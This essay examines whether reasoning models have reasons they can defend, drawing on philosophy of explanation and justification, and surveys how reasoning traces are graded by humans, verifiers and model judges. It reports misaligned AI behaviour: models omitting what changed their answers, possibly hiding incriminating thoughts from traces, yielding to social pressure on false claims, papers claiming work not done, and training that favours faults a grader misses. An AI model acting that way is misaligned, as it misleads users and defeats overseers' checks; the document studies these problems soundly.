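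If a model can't have reasons, it can't defend or withdraw them either, and someone else would have to meet the requirement of answerability. Philosophers first debated this question about programs that score job applicants and prisoners. Those programs don't write reasoning traces, so some of the arguments need adjusting before they apply to reasoning models.

### Reasons in a hiring program

The field of explainable AI develops ways to explain the outputs of opaque systems. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that the field should aim to give a system's reasons. In their main example, a manager named Herbert hires staff with the help of a ranking program. He thinks an applicant named April belongs in the top three, but the program leaves her out. It may have detected something he missed, or it may be biased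 against her as a Black woman. Herbert can't tell which without knowing the program's reasons, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the program or his own judgment. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the decision.

To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know whether he and the program differ over the facts or over how the facts bear on hiring April. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for her degree, like an undercutting defeater, and also as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but sees the bribe as a sign of useful family connections. If he learned only that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell which of these roles the bribe had played.

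On this account, a motivating reason is information that helps determine the output, whether or not the program is aware of it, so a program can have motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues also count a system as reasoning if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions from certain premises, a thin sense of reasoning that they develop from Boghossian's work on inference. But Boghossian gives the example of a depressive whose happy thoughts always trigger thoughts of suffering, and he denies that this person is reasoning, even though the person has such a disposition. The thin definition makes it easy for a program to have reasons, but it also covers mere associations, which nobody expects a person to defend.

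Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, reaches a similar view through Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Chess players do this when they assume that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win. A network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending might behave as if it believed that prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 out of 10, or if they have many earlier offences, and that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. An observer could then predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence rates 7.

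Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided it is brief and predicts the system's outputs well. In one well-known case, researchers found that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can dismiss the classification as unjustified without knowing anything else about the network, because snow isn't a property of wolves.

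This standard works poorly when factors are correlated, because either one may predict the output. Zerilli considers a risk tool that uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation that cites race instead. He grants that the explanation would be somewhat misleading, but still values it if it predicts the scores accurately. It would be much less useful to a prisoner who wanted to correct an error in her criminal record.

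Some of the same philosophers have since made a stronger claim. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. According to the programme for a Utrecht University workshop, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), they hold that explaining a system's outputs by its own practical reasons can faithfully describe what drives them, and isn't just a convenient fiction. The 2022 paper suggests why success might matter. A system that gives good recommendations in many different situations isn't just lucky, so it must respond to the facts that favour them. But an animal that flees a predator also responds to a fact that favours fleeing, though on McDowell's account not as a reason.

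### The case against

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that causal explanations suit these systems better. Philosophers have two main kinds of view about what it takes to explain a decision by citing someone's reasons, and he argues that neither fits these systems.

On causal and dispositional views, a reason is, roughly, a state that causes or disposes a person to act. The finance minister's concern for her husband's company caused the tax on sugary drinks, but she also saw the company's profits as counting in favour of the tax, which is a normative attitude. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. A hiring program may raise an applicant's score because she has a degree, but that doesn't amount to a view that a degree ought to count.

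On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer questions such as "Why does it matter that she went to Yale?", and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that opaque models and the methods that explain them don't meet these conditions. He adds that talk of a model's reasons may lead users to expect too much of the explanations and rely on them too much.

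Some of this changes when a model writes and rereads its own steps. A classifier can't answer the question about Yale, but a reasoning model will, at length. In its trace, it may also state that one fact supports a conclusion and another cancels that support, which is what Herbert wanted to know. This only partly answers the interpretative objection, because what the model says must also be accurate, and in hint tests many models have omitted what changed their answers. The causal objection still applies almost unchanged. A person who sincerely writes "this counts in her favour" expresses a normative attitude, but the two sides dispute whether a model that writes it does too.

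Zerilli's argument needs more revision. He thought it safe to assume good faith because the systems he discussed weren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption is no longer safe. OpenAI, for example, worries that models could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of their traces. His predictive test still works, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash's appeal to hemispheres in the river question, for example, would lead us to predict that it would answer "yes" to the reversed question, but it usually didn't.

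Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, extends the case to AI systems in general. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he suggests that they have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", roughly the shared practices and concerns that give talk of reasons its point. He allows that in limited domains a system might still respond to morally relevant features of a situation. The argument doesn't depend on what a system writes, so a better trace wouldn't answer it. It is also hard to test, since sharing a form of life seems to be a matter of degree.

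### Living up to stated reasons

Both sides treat a reason as something a decision-maker already has, which an explanation reports correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers of mind such as Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that people who state their reasons also commit themselves to acting in line with them. On this *regulative* view, also called *mindshaping*, a manager who says "I turned him down because he lacks experience" commits herself to treating lack of experience as a ground for refusal. If she hires an equally inexperienced applicant the next day, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. People learn to avoid such criticism by acting in line with the reasons they have given, so a statement of reasons can become more accurate after someone makes it.

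Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments support this view. Participants who had defended a face they never chose tended to pick that face when they chose again later. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback that they had endorsed the opposite of their real position on a political policy. Many accepted the false position as their own, and their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. Those reasons predicted their later answers fairly well, even though they were false accounts of the original ones.

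Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs. But in earlier work he argued that its explanations lack the regulative effect of human ones, which push people to act on the reasons they give. The usual methods build a second, simpler program that imitates the decision-making program on cases similar to the one being explained. This second program can't change how the first makes decisions. Suppose a parole tool relies on ethnicity, and the explaining program cites age, which correlates with it. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. If a parole officer gave age as her reason, even mistakenly, she would be under pressure to decide by age from then on. Forcing the tool to follow its simple explanation would make it less accurate, and accuracy was the reason for using a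 complex tool.

He also warns that people may trust these explanations more than they should. People learn to accept reasons from others partly because those who give reasons usually try to live up to them, and people may assume that software does the same. Part of his evidence that people usually succeed in this is that they rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, but such accusations could also be rare because few people keep track of the reasons others give.

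The argument about explaining programs doesn't apply directly to a reasoning model, which produces both the reasons and the decision. The reasons stay in the text that the model reads before each later answer, so they can affect what it does next, but they usually disappear when the conversation ends. A parole officer's commitment to her reasons carries over from one prisoner to the next, but a model that handles each prisoner in a new conversation won't have its earlier reasons unless its developers store them and give them back to it.

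Researchers could test for a regulative effect by checking whether a model's later answers fit the reasons it gave. Suppose a model decides on a loan application and then on a second one to which the same reason clearly applies. In half of the conversations, it has to state its reason for the first decision. If, to use invented figures, the second decision fits the model's usual reason in 85 of 100 conversations where it stated that reason and in 60 of 100 where it didn't, then stating the reason raised the rate by 25 percentage points. A third group of conversations should attribute the same reason to a human loan officer. If the model follows that reason as often as it follows its own stated reason, it is probably following whatever reason appears in the text rather than holding itself to what it said.

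Another experiment would check whether the model withdraws a refuted reason. Some challenges should be sound, such as a payslip that proves the model misread the applicant's income, and others empty, such as a user's remark that the decision is disappointing. The main measure would be the gap between the withdrawal rates for the two kinds of challenge. A model that withdraws its reason after 90% of the sound challenges seems responsive, but much less so if it also does this after 80% of the empty ones.

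### Commitment and entitlement

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats this kind of accountability as part of what it is to assert something. A speaker who asserts a claim undertakes a *commitment* to it and to what follows from it, along with a responsibility to defend it if challenged. She is *entitled* to the commitment if she has the standing to make it, for instance because she can give good reasons for it. She loses that entitlement if she is also committed to something incompatible. Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each participant keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements.

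On Brandom's account, a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red asserts nothing, even if it is as reliable as a person, because it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red or what would rule it out. A model does much better here. After writing 91 = 7 × 13, it can usually say that 91 isn't prime and that finding an arithmetical error would remove the support for this conclusion, but this doesn't settle whether it has undertaken a commitment.

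Philosophers who apply Brandom's ideas to AI disagree. *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) considers the suggestion that recommendation systems have already entered Sellars's space of reasons. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues that an AI system can inhabit that space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network is. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) starts from the claim that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, and argues that this affects when its outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

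The main question is whether giving and asking for reasons takes only the right abilities or also something to lose. A scientist who keeps making claims she can't defend loses her colleagues' trust, which she has a stake in keeping. Users can stop trusting a model, but it is unclear whether the model loses anything when they do. The abilities are also hard to judge from a single answer, because Brandom's standard depends largely on how a speaker repairs or withdraws a claim after a challenge. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies that standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

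Even if a model can't undertake commitments, the organisation that uses it can. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Keeping a commitment under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to claims that people almost never give up. They use *core belief* to mean a belief on which many others depend, so people protect it even when they can't answer an objection to it. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

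Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure and chose each move according to the model's last reply. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about knowledge, exploited earlier concessions or argued about the argument itself, but offered no evidence about the claim. A model capitulated if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the truth didn't count. These are examples from the older models:

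| False statement | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain | Friends should trust each other | Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted the claim |
| The Moon landing was fake | The model has no real knowledge, so it can't be sure | GPT-4o called accepting the claim "reasonable" |
| Evolution is false | Partners need shared beliefs | Models stopped defending evolution, and some denied it |
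| The Earth is flat | The model can't verify its scientific sources | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o stated that the Earth is flat |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The model's doubts about knowledge must apply to arithmetic too | DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped defending 2 + 2 = 4 |

Some of the newer models resisted for longer and rejected tactics that had worked before, but Sokol and colleagues still found ways to make the tested models give up such claims. They take this as evidence that these claims are not core beliefs for the models. The experiment shows that models can give way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use or that the models protect central claims no better than trivial ones. The Moon case is also doubtful, since calling a belief reasonable is different from holding it. Developers have released much stronger models since February, and those need testing too.

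These failures count against answerability, because friendship with a user has no bearing on which city is Spain's capital. In the arithmetic case, the model had made concessions about knowledge and certainty that seemed incompatible with its confidence that 2 + 2 = 4. On Brandom's account, someone in that position has to give up one or the other, but a sensible person would give up the concessions.

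But firmness alone wouldn't make a model answerable. People often protect their core beliefs by making up excuses, and a model that did the same would withstand Sokol and colleagues' challenges while ignoring every refutation. A good test therefore has to include challenges that should change the model's answer. In earlier work by Wilie and colleagues, even large models performed near chance when they had to decide whether new information called for a different conclusion. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

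### Whether inconsistency is a fault in the model

*Coherence norms* require a person's attitudes to fit together. For example, she shouldn't believe both a claim and its negation. If she believes that 91 = 7 × 13 and that no product of two smaller whole numbers is prime, she shouldn't believe that 91 is prime. Because these norms govern beliefs, some philosophers argue that they apply to a model only if it has beliefs. A library isn't irrational for containing books both for and against evolution. If a model, like a library, has no beliefs, its contradictions are a defect for users but don't make it irrational.

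Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue in "Are Language Models Rational?" (2024) that coherence norms apply to only some language models. They propose measuring how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Sokol and colleagues use a behavioural standard instead, checking whether a model endorses a claim, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They don't claim to settle whether models have beliefs.

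A trace can be graded without settling whether a model can have reasons. A trace that contradicts itself fails to support its conclusion, whether or not anything believes it. Commitments in Brandom's sense may not require belief either. A spokesman who announces a refund policy commits his company to it even if he privately expects the company not to honor it. So an operator that presents a model's statements as its own could have an obligation to its customers to keep those statements consistent, even if the model has no beliefs. The argument from belief rules out only the conclusion that the model itself was irrational.

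### Justifying a decision without the model's reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) try to avoid the question of what a model's reasons are. In their view, explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, which the usual methods of explainable AI are supposed to provide but don't. Justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, which people can supply themselves. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. They point out that doctors already trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

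Babic and colleagues, like Wasserstrom, draw a comparison with judges. An American appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't investigate what really moved him, even if she suspects that he favours the police. Babic and colleagues go further than Wasserstrom, because they don't require the justification to come from whoever made the decision. They are sceptical of automating justification, since they think choosing between moral principles is a job for people.

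In one example from Babic and colleagues, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The other fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and the algorithm puts all of them first. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. His place is hard to justify by expected benefit, and people can see that without inspecting the algorithm. Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys, which weakens any defense of the ranking as a random draw.

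Under this approach, a hospital could ignore the reasoning trace and defend the ranking on its own grounds, so it wouldn't matter whether the trace was faithful or whether the model had reasons at all.

### The loan refused on a good ground that played no part

A harder test for the approach is the loan applicant whose income really is too low, but whom the bank's model refused because of her postcode. Babic and colleagues discuss another refused applicant, Steve. A standard method would fit a simple model to his case and produce the explanation that he would have received the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher. They reject this as a rationalisation. The bank could instead give the normative reason that people with such low incomes are unlikely to be able to repay. That reason also applies to the applicant refused because of her postcode, so if an appeal considered only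 the quality of the reason, her refusal would stand.

Suppose that 1,000 people with equally low incomes apply, 500 from each of two postcodes, and the model refuses 450 from the first postcode and 150 from the second. Low income is an adequate ground for all 600 refusals, but it applies equally to the 400 people who got loans, so it can't justify the difference between the postcodes. A reviewer who examined each refusal separately would uphold them all and miss the pattern.

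A borrowed justification can therefore hide discrimination. Baum and colleagues note that a hiring system can discriminate through innocent-looking details such as an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode. If Herbert learns that these details decided April's ranking, he may realise that her university is historically Black and her neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system rates similar applicants. If someone else supplied a different reason, such as her lack of experience, he would have no cause to check.

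Babic and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also want the overall pattern of decisions and the process behind it to be justified. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak but refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests miss illness more often in Black patients. The same kind of review would reveal the bank's use of postcodes.

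But that review requires finding out why the imbalance arose, and normative reasons can't explain that. Babic and colleagues also concede that a trial judge's motive would matter if there were evidence of a bribe. Their approach avoids the question of whether a model has reasons in the full sense that Graff denies, but it still leaves the question of what the model's decisions depend on. Someone can investigate that by changing an applicant's postcode, leaving her income alone and running the model again.

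### What the bank owes the applicant

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable to the people it affects. In one of their examples, a model scores a loan applicant's risk of default, starting from a baseline of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. This breakdown explains which facts raised the applicant's score, but not why two defaults should count three times as much as a stable job, or why the bank set its threshold where it did.

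European law doesn't clearly entitle her to that either. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement for justification in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act uses the language of accountability but doesn't frame any duty as a duty to justify.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to have automated decisions explained is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Babic and colleagues think that affected people need a right to a justification instead, though not for every automated decision. Requiring one for each trade by a financial algorithm would make little sense, but it seems particularly important for decisions about scarce medical care. For many cases in between, people could apply for a justification, as they apply for an appeal. Having to give one checks the decision-maker's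 power by forcing them to commit to a reason that others can examine. It also shows respect for someone whose needs will go unmet.

A justification isn't adequate just because the applicant accepts it. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, and they warn that institutions can use justifications to placate people. The refused applicant might well accept that her income is too low, but only because nobody has told her about the postcodes.

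The bank would be answerable for its stated reason only if it was prepared to act on that reason. It would have to reconsider her application if her income rose, and explain why it lent to 400 people with the same income. If it couldn't do that, it would have to withdraw the reason. It could also adopt the reason as its policy and overrule the model whenever the two conflicted. Low income would then decide future applications, as the regulative view predicts for a person who gives that reason, but the bank would still have to review the cases of people it had already refused.

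## Who grades the traces, and what rewarding the grade does

A bank that vouches for its model's reasons has to check them first, but it can't have an expert read every refusal, so it needs a grader. A pass from one kind of grader can be worth much less than a pass from another. *Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes ranking automatic graders by where their standard of truth comes from and what their verdicts guarantee, and both questions are worth asking about human graders too.

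| Grader | What it takes in | Verdict | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A theorem and a proof in a formal language | Accept or reject | Accepts a sound proof of the wrong theorem; rejects a sound argument with a small gap |
| Expert marking steps | The problem, the trace and often the right answer | A label for each step, up to the first bad one | Overlooks subtle mistakes; differs from other experts about what counts as one |
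| Expert marking whole proofs | The proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme | A mark, often from 0 to 7 | Differs over partial credit; relies on a faulty reference solution |
| Model as judge | The text, sometimes with a reference solution | A score, usually with written criticism | Credits convincing mistakes; invents faults |

A proof checker offers the strongest guarantee, but only for arguments written in a formal language. Most traces are prose that nobody will formalize, so people or models have to grade them.

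### Marking steps by hand

*Outcome supervision* gives a model feedback on its final answer alone, while *process supervision* gives it feedback on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school word problems. Annotators read each of the model's solutions beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

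| How the model learned | How it chose among its solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | A trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | A trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Outcome supervision produced nearly as many correct answers as process supervision, but the solutions leading to those answers had many more faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the annotators often disagreed. On average, an annotator found a fault in 12.4% of the outcome-supervised solutions with correct answers, but both annotators found one in only 2.1%, and at least one did in 22.8%.

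Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels, about 800,000, for the steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. In one problem, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The labeller reads "x/(3x − 7) = 2/5", then "5x = 2(3x − 7)", then "5x = 6x − 14", and marks each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct but brings the solution no closer. Labellers could join the main phase of the project if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

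These labels trained a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each would score 82%. Lightman and colleagues used the model to choose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The chosen solution had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Uesato and colleagues had found that step labels improved final answers much less, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the earlier study having fewer labels.

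To make the best use of the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, so the process reward model was trained on few examples of bad steps that led to a right answer, which are the examples most needed for grading justification.

Usefulness is harder to grade than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels the steps of a model that searches for documents to answer questions. In an audit of those labels, agreement was 0.82 for answers but 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added new and useful information, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

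Experts can also grade against a solution that is wrong. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems, with answers, to the TheoPhysEval test. They first judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 90% of them, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). They then gave the model the human solutions for comparison, and it pointed out subtle errors in some of them. After rechecking, the physicists credited it with solving 49 of the problems. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin said that one of the faulty solutions was his.

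### Models that grade proofs

A model in training can produce proofs much faster than experts can mark them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, called a verifier, to do the marking. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's.

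A verifier that gave a bad proof 0 earned this reward in full even if the faults it listed didn't exist. It could therefore give the right score for invalid reasons, just as a model can reach a right answer through an invalid trace. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the verifier's criticism, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The rise partly reflects the verifier's training to satisfy the meta-verifier.

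Shao and colleagues used the verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. This model also had to mark its own work, because it had tended to call its proofs correct when the verifier easily found flaws. Provided that the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-criticism),

where s′ is now the model's mark for its own proof and s is the verifier's. Suppose the proof is worthless. If the model gives itself full marks, it earns 0, and if it identifies the fatal error accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. In the end, with a great deal of computation per problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked those proofs.

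A newer system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, follows much of this design but drops the reward for self-assessment. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where gold required 29. During its search for proofs, two versions of the model each judged every candidate eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. An audit of 300 proofs compared this rule with looser ones.

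| Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule suits a search because rejecting a correct proof only causes a delay, since the system can keep improving it, whereas accepting an incorrect one can end the search. Rejecting 81% of correct proofs would be unacceptable in an examiner.

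In this audit, a proof counts as "correct" if a jury of three models from other companies gave it full marks. Such a jury can be wrong. On two of the olympiad problems, both the jury and the system's own graders credited proofs that the official graders gave only one point out of seven. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" of model-based grading.

Asking similar models again doesn't remove a blind spot. One proof in the audit relied on a false claim about rearranging columns, and a counterexample refutes the proof's conclusion. The jury caught the error, but three versions of Nemotron judged the proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times. If each judgment had an independent one-in-five chance of missing the error, 24 misses in a row would practically never happen.

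Models do worse when they must award partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions from a 2025 American olympiad. Two experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a *weighted kappa*, on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and a disagreement of three marks counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave identical marks to 58% of the proofs and were within one mark on 85%.

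No model scored as high as 0.70 against the experts' marks, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Some models marked too high and others too low. In one set-up with the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 marks too many on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model argue for every possible mark and then judge those arguments, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63. But their method needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

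### Arguments without a marking scheme

Some arguments can't have a reference solution, such as the case for running one experiment instead of another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. A proposal is a finished text, not a reasoning trace, but anyone grading either a proposal or a trace about an open question has only expert opinion as a standard.

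Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Sometimes one of them had misread the text. Among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and they estimate that researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

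The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and with so few pairs each score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric discouraged this. When the question was removed, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

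The lowest score was about 41%, which may be bad luck on a test this small. Doing well on general tests of AI agents evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and Baig and colleagues note that both were among the strongest models on those general tests.

A model can disagree with the researchers and still be right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. A stronger test would be to carry out both proposals in a pair and see which produced more useful results, but that would be slow and expensive.

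A judge has more evidence when it can compare a text with a record of the work. Inc. Russia reports an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used GPT-6 Astra to judge the resulting 135 papers. The judge failed 114 of them on scientific integrity. Most of these described work that the system hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted its own logs. Scientists agreed with the judge's verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine competitors, and 11 of the 21 papers it passed were its own. Those may have been the best papers, but models tend to favour their own work. Ospanov and colleagues therefore excluded the model that generated their synthetic proofs from their tests of graders.

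### How far to trust a verdict

A grader's error rates don't directly show how far to trust its verdicts. The strict Nemotron panel accepted only 1.1% of incorrect proofs, but 2 of the 25 proofs it accepted (8%) were incorrect, because it graded many incorrect proofs and rejected most of the correct ones.

The *base rate*, here the share of traces that are invalid before grading, makes a large difference. In the experiments with artificial word problems, 31.6% of right answers to problems with 23 operations had invalid traces, compared with 0.5% for problems with 15. Suppose a grader catches 80% of invalid traces and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. Here is what would happen to 20,000 traces at each base rate.

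| | 31.6% invalid | 0.5% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traces caught | 5,056 | 80 |
| Invalid traces passed | 1,264 | 20 |
| Valid traces wrongly rejected | 684 | 995 |
| Valid traces passed | 12,996 | 18,905 |
| Share of passed traces that are invalid | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 11.9% | 92.6% |

In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of invalid traces that the grader catches and f the share of valid traces that it rejects, then

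- the share of passed traces that are invalid is b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)];
- the share of rejections that are mistaken is (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bc].

On the harder problems, about one in eleven passed traces is invalid. On the easier ones, a passed trace is very likely to be valid, but so are most rejected traces, since only 80 of the 1,075 are invalid. Rereading them all to find those 80 might be worth the trouble if the traces recommended medical treatment, but not if they were answers to homework.

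A second grader with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Passing only the traces that both graders passed would then reduce the 8.9% to 2.0%. If both made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8.9%, and Nemotron's 24 mistaken judgments suggest that similar models can make nearly the same mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches 80% of invalid traces at both lengths, which is unlikely. In the word-problem experiments, surface checks missed a much larger share of invalid traces on the shorter problems. So a developer has to measure a grader's error rates on the kind of trace it will grade.

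### When the grade becomes a reward

Once a developer rewards a model for good grades, the traces change. The model may learn to give better arguments, or only arguments that the grader finds more convincing.

Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding a trained grader's approval improves a model's arguments. Among models that began with only a few worked examples, 12.4% of correct solutions contained a faulty step when training rewarded right answers, compared with 5.5% when it rewarded the grader's approval. Human annotators counted the faults, so the improvement wasn't just higher scores from the trained grader. But the annotators disagreed so much that the ranges for the two models overlap. Lightman and colleagues' results don't settle whether such training improves arguments, because they used their grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a model.

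An invented example shows how training could produce both effects. In it, 60% of a model's traces are valid, 32% have faults that the grader always catches, and 8% have faults that it never catches. The grader therefore catches 80% of invalid traces, and we again assume it rejects 5% of valid ones. In each round of training, each kind of trace becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passes.

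| Rounds of training | Valid | Faults the grader catches | Faults the grader misses | All traces that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 65% |
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 96% |
| 50 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 98% |

The first round greatly improves the traces. After that they get worse while their grades stay high or rise, because traces with hidden faults always pass and valid traces pass only 95% of the time. By then the grader catches none of the remaining faults, although a developer who tested it before training would believe that it catches 80%. If traces with hidden faults passed only 90% of the time, valid traces would eventually become the most common. The outcome depends on whether some kind of bad argument passes the grader more often than a good one does.

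Developers can retrain the grader as the model changes. Shao and colleagues did this in every round, using new proofs that were hard for the grader to judge. In the last two rounds, their automatic system supplied all the labels. Those labels agreed well with experts' judgments when checked, but automatic labels are least likely to correct an error that the models share. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a trained step grader brings back the opportunity for gaming that exact answer checks had removed, and recommends checking each step with a program instead. Such checks work only where someone can specify in advance what a correct step looks like.

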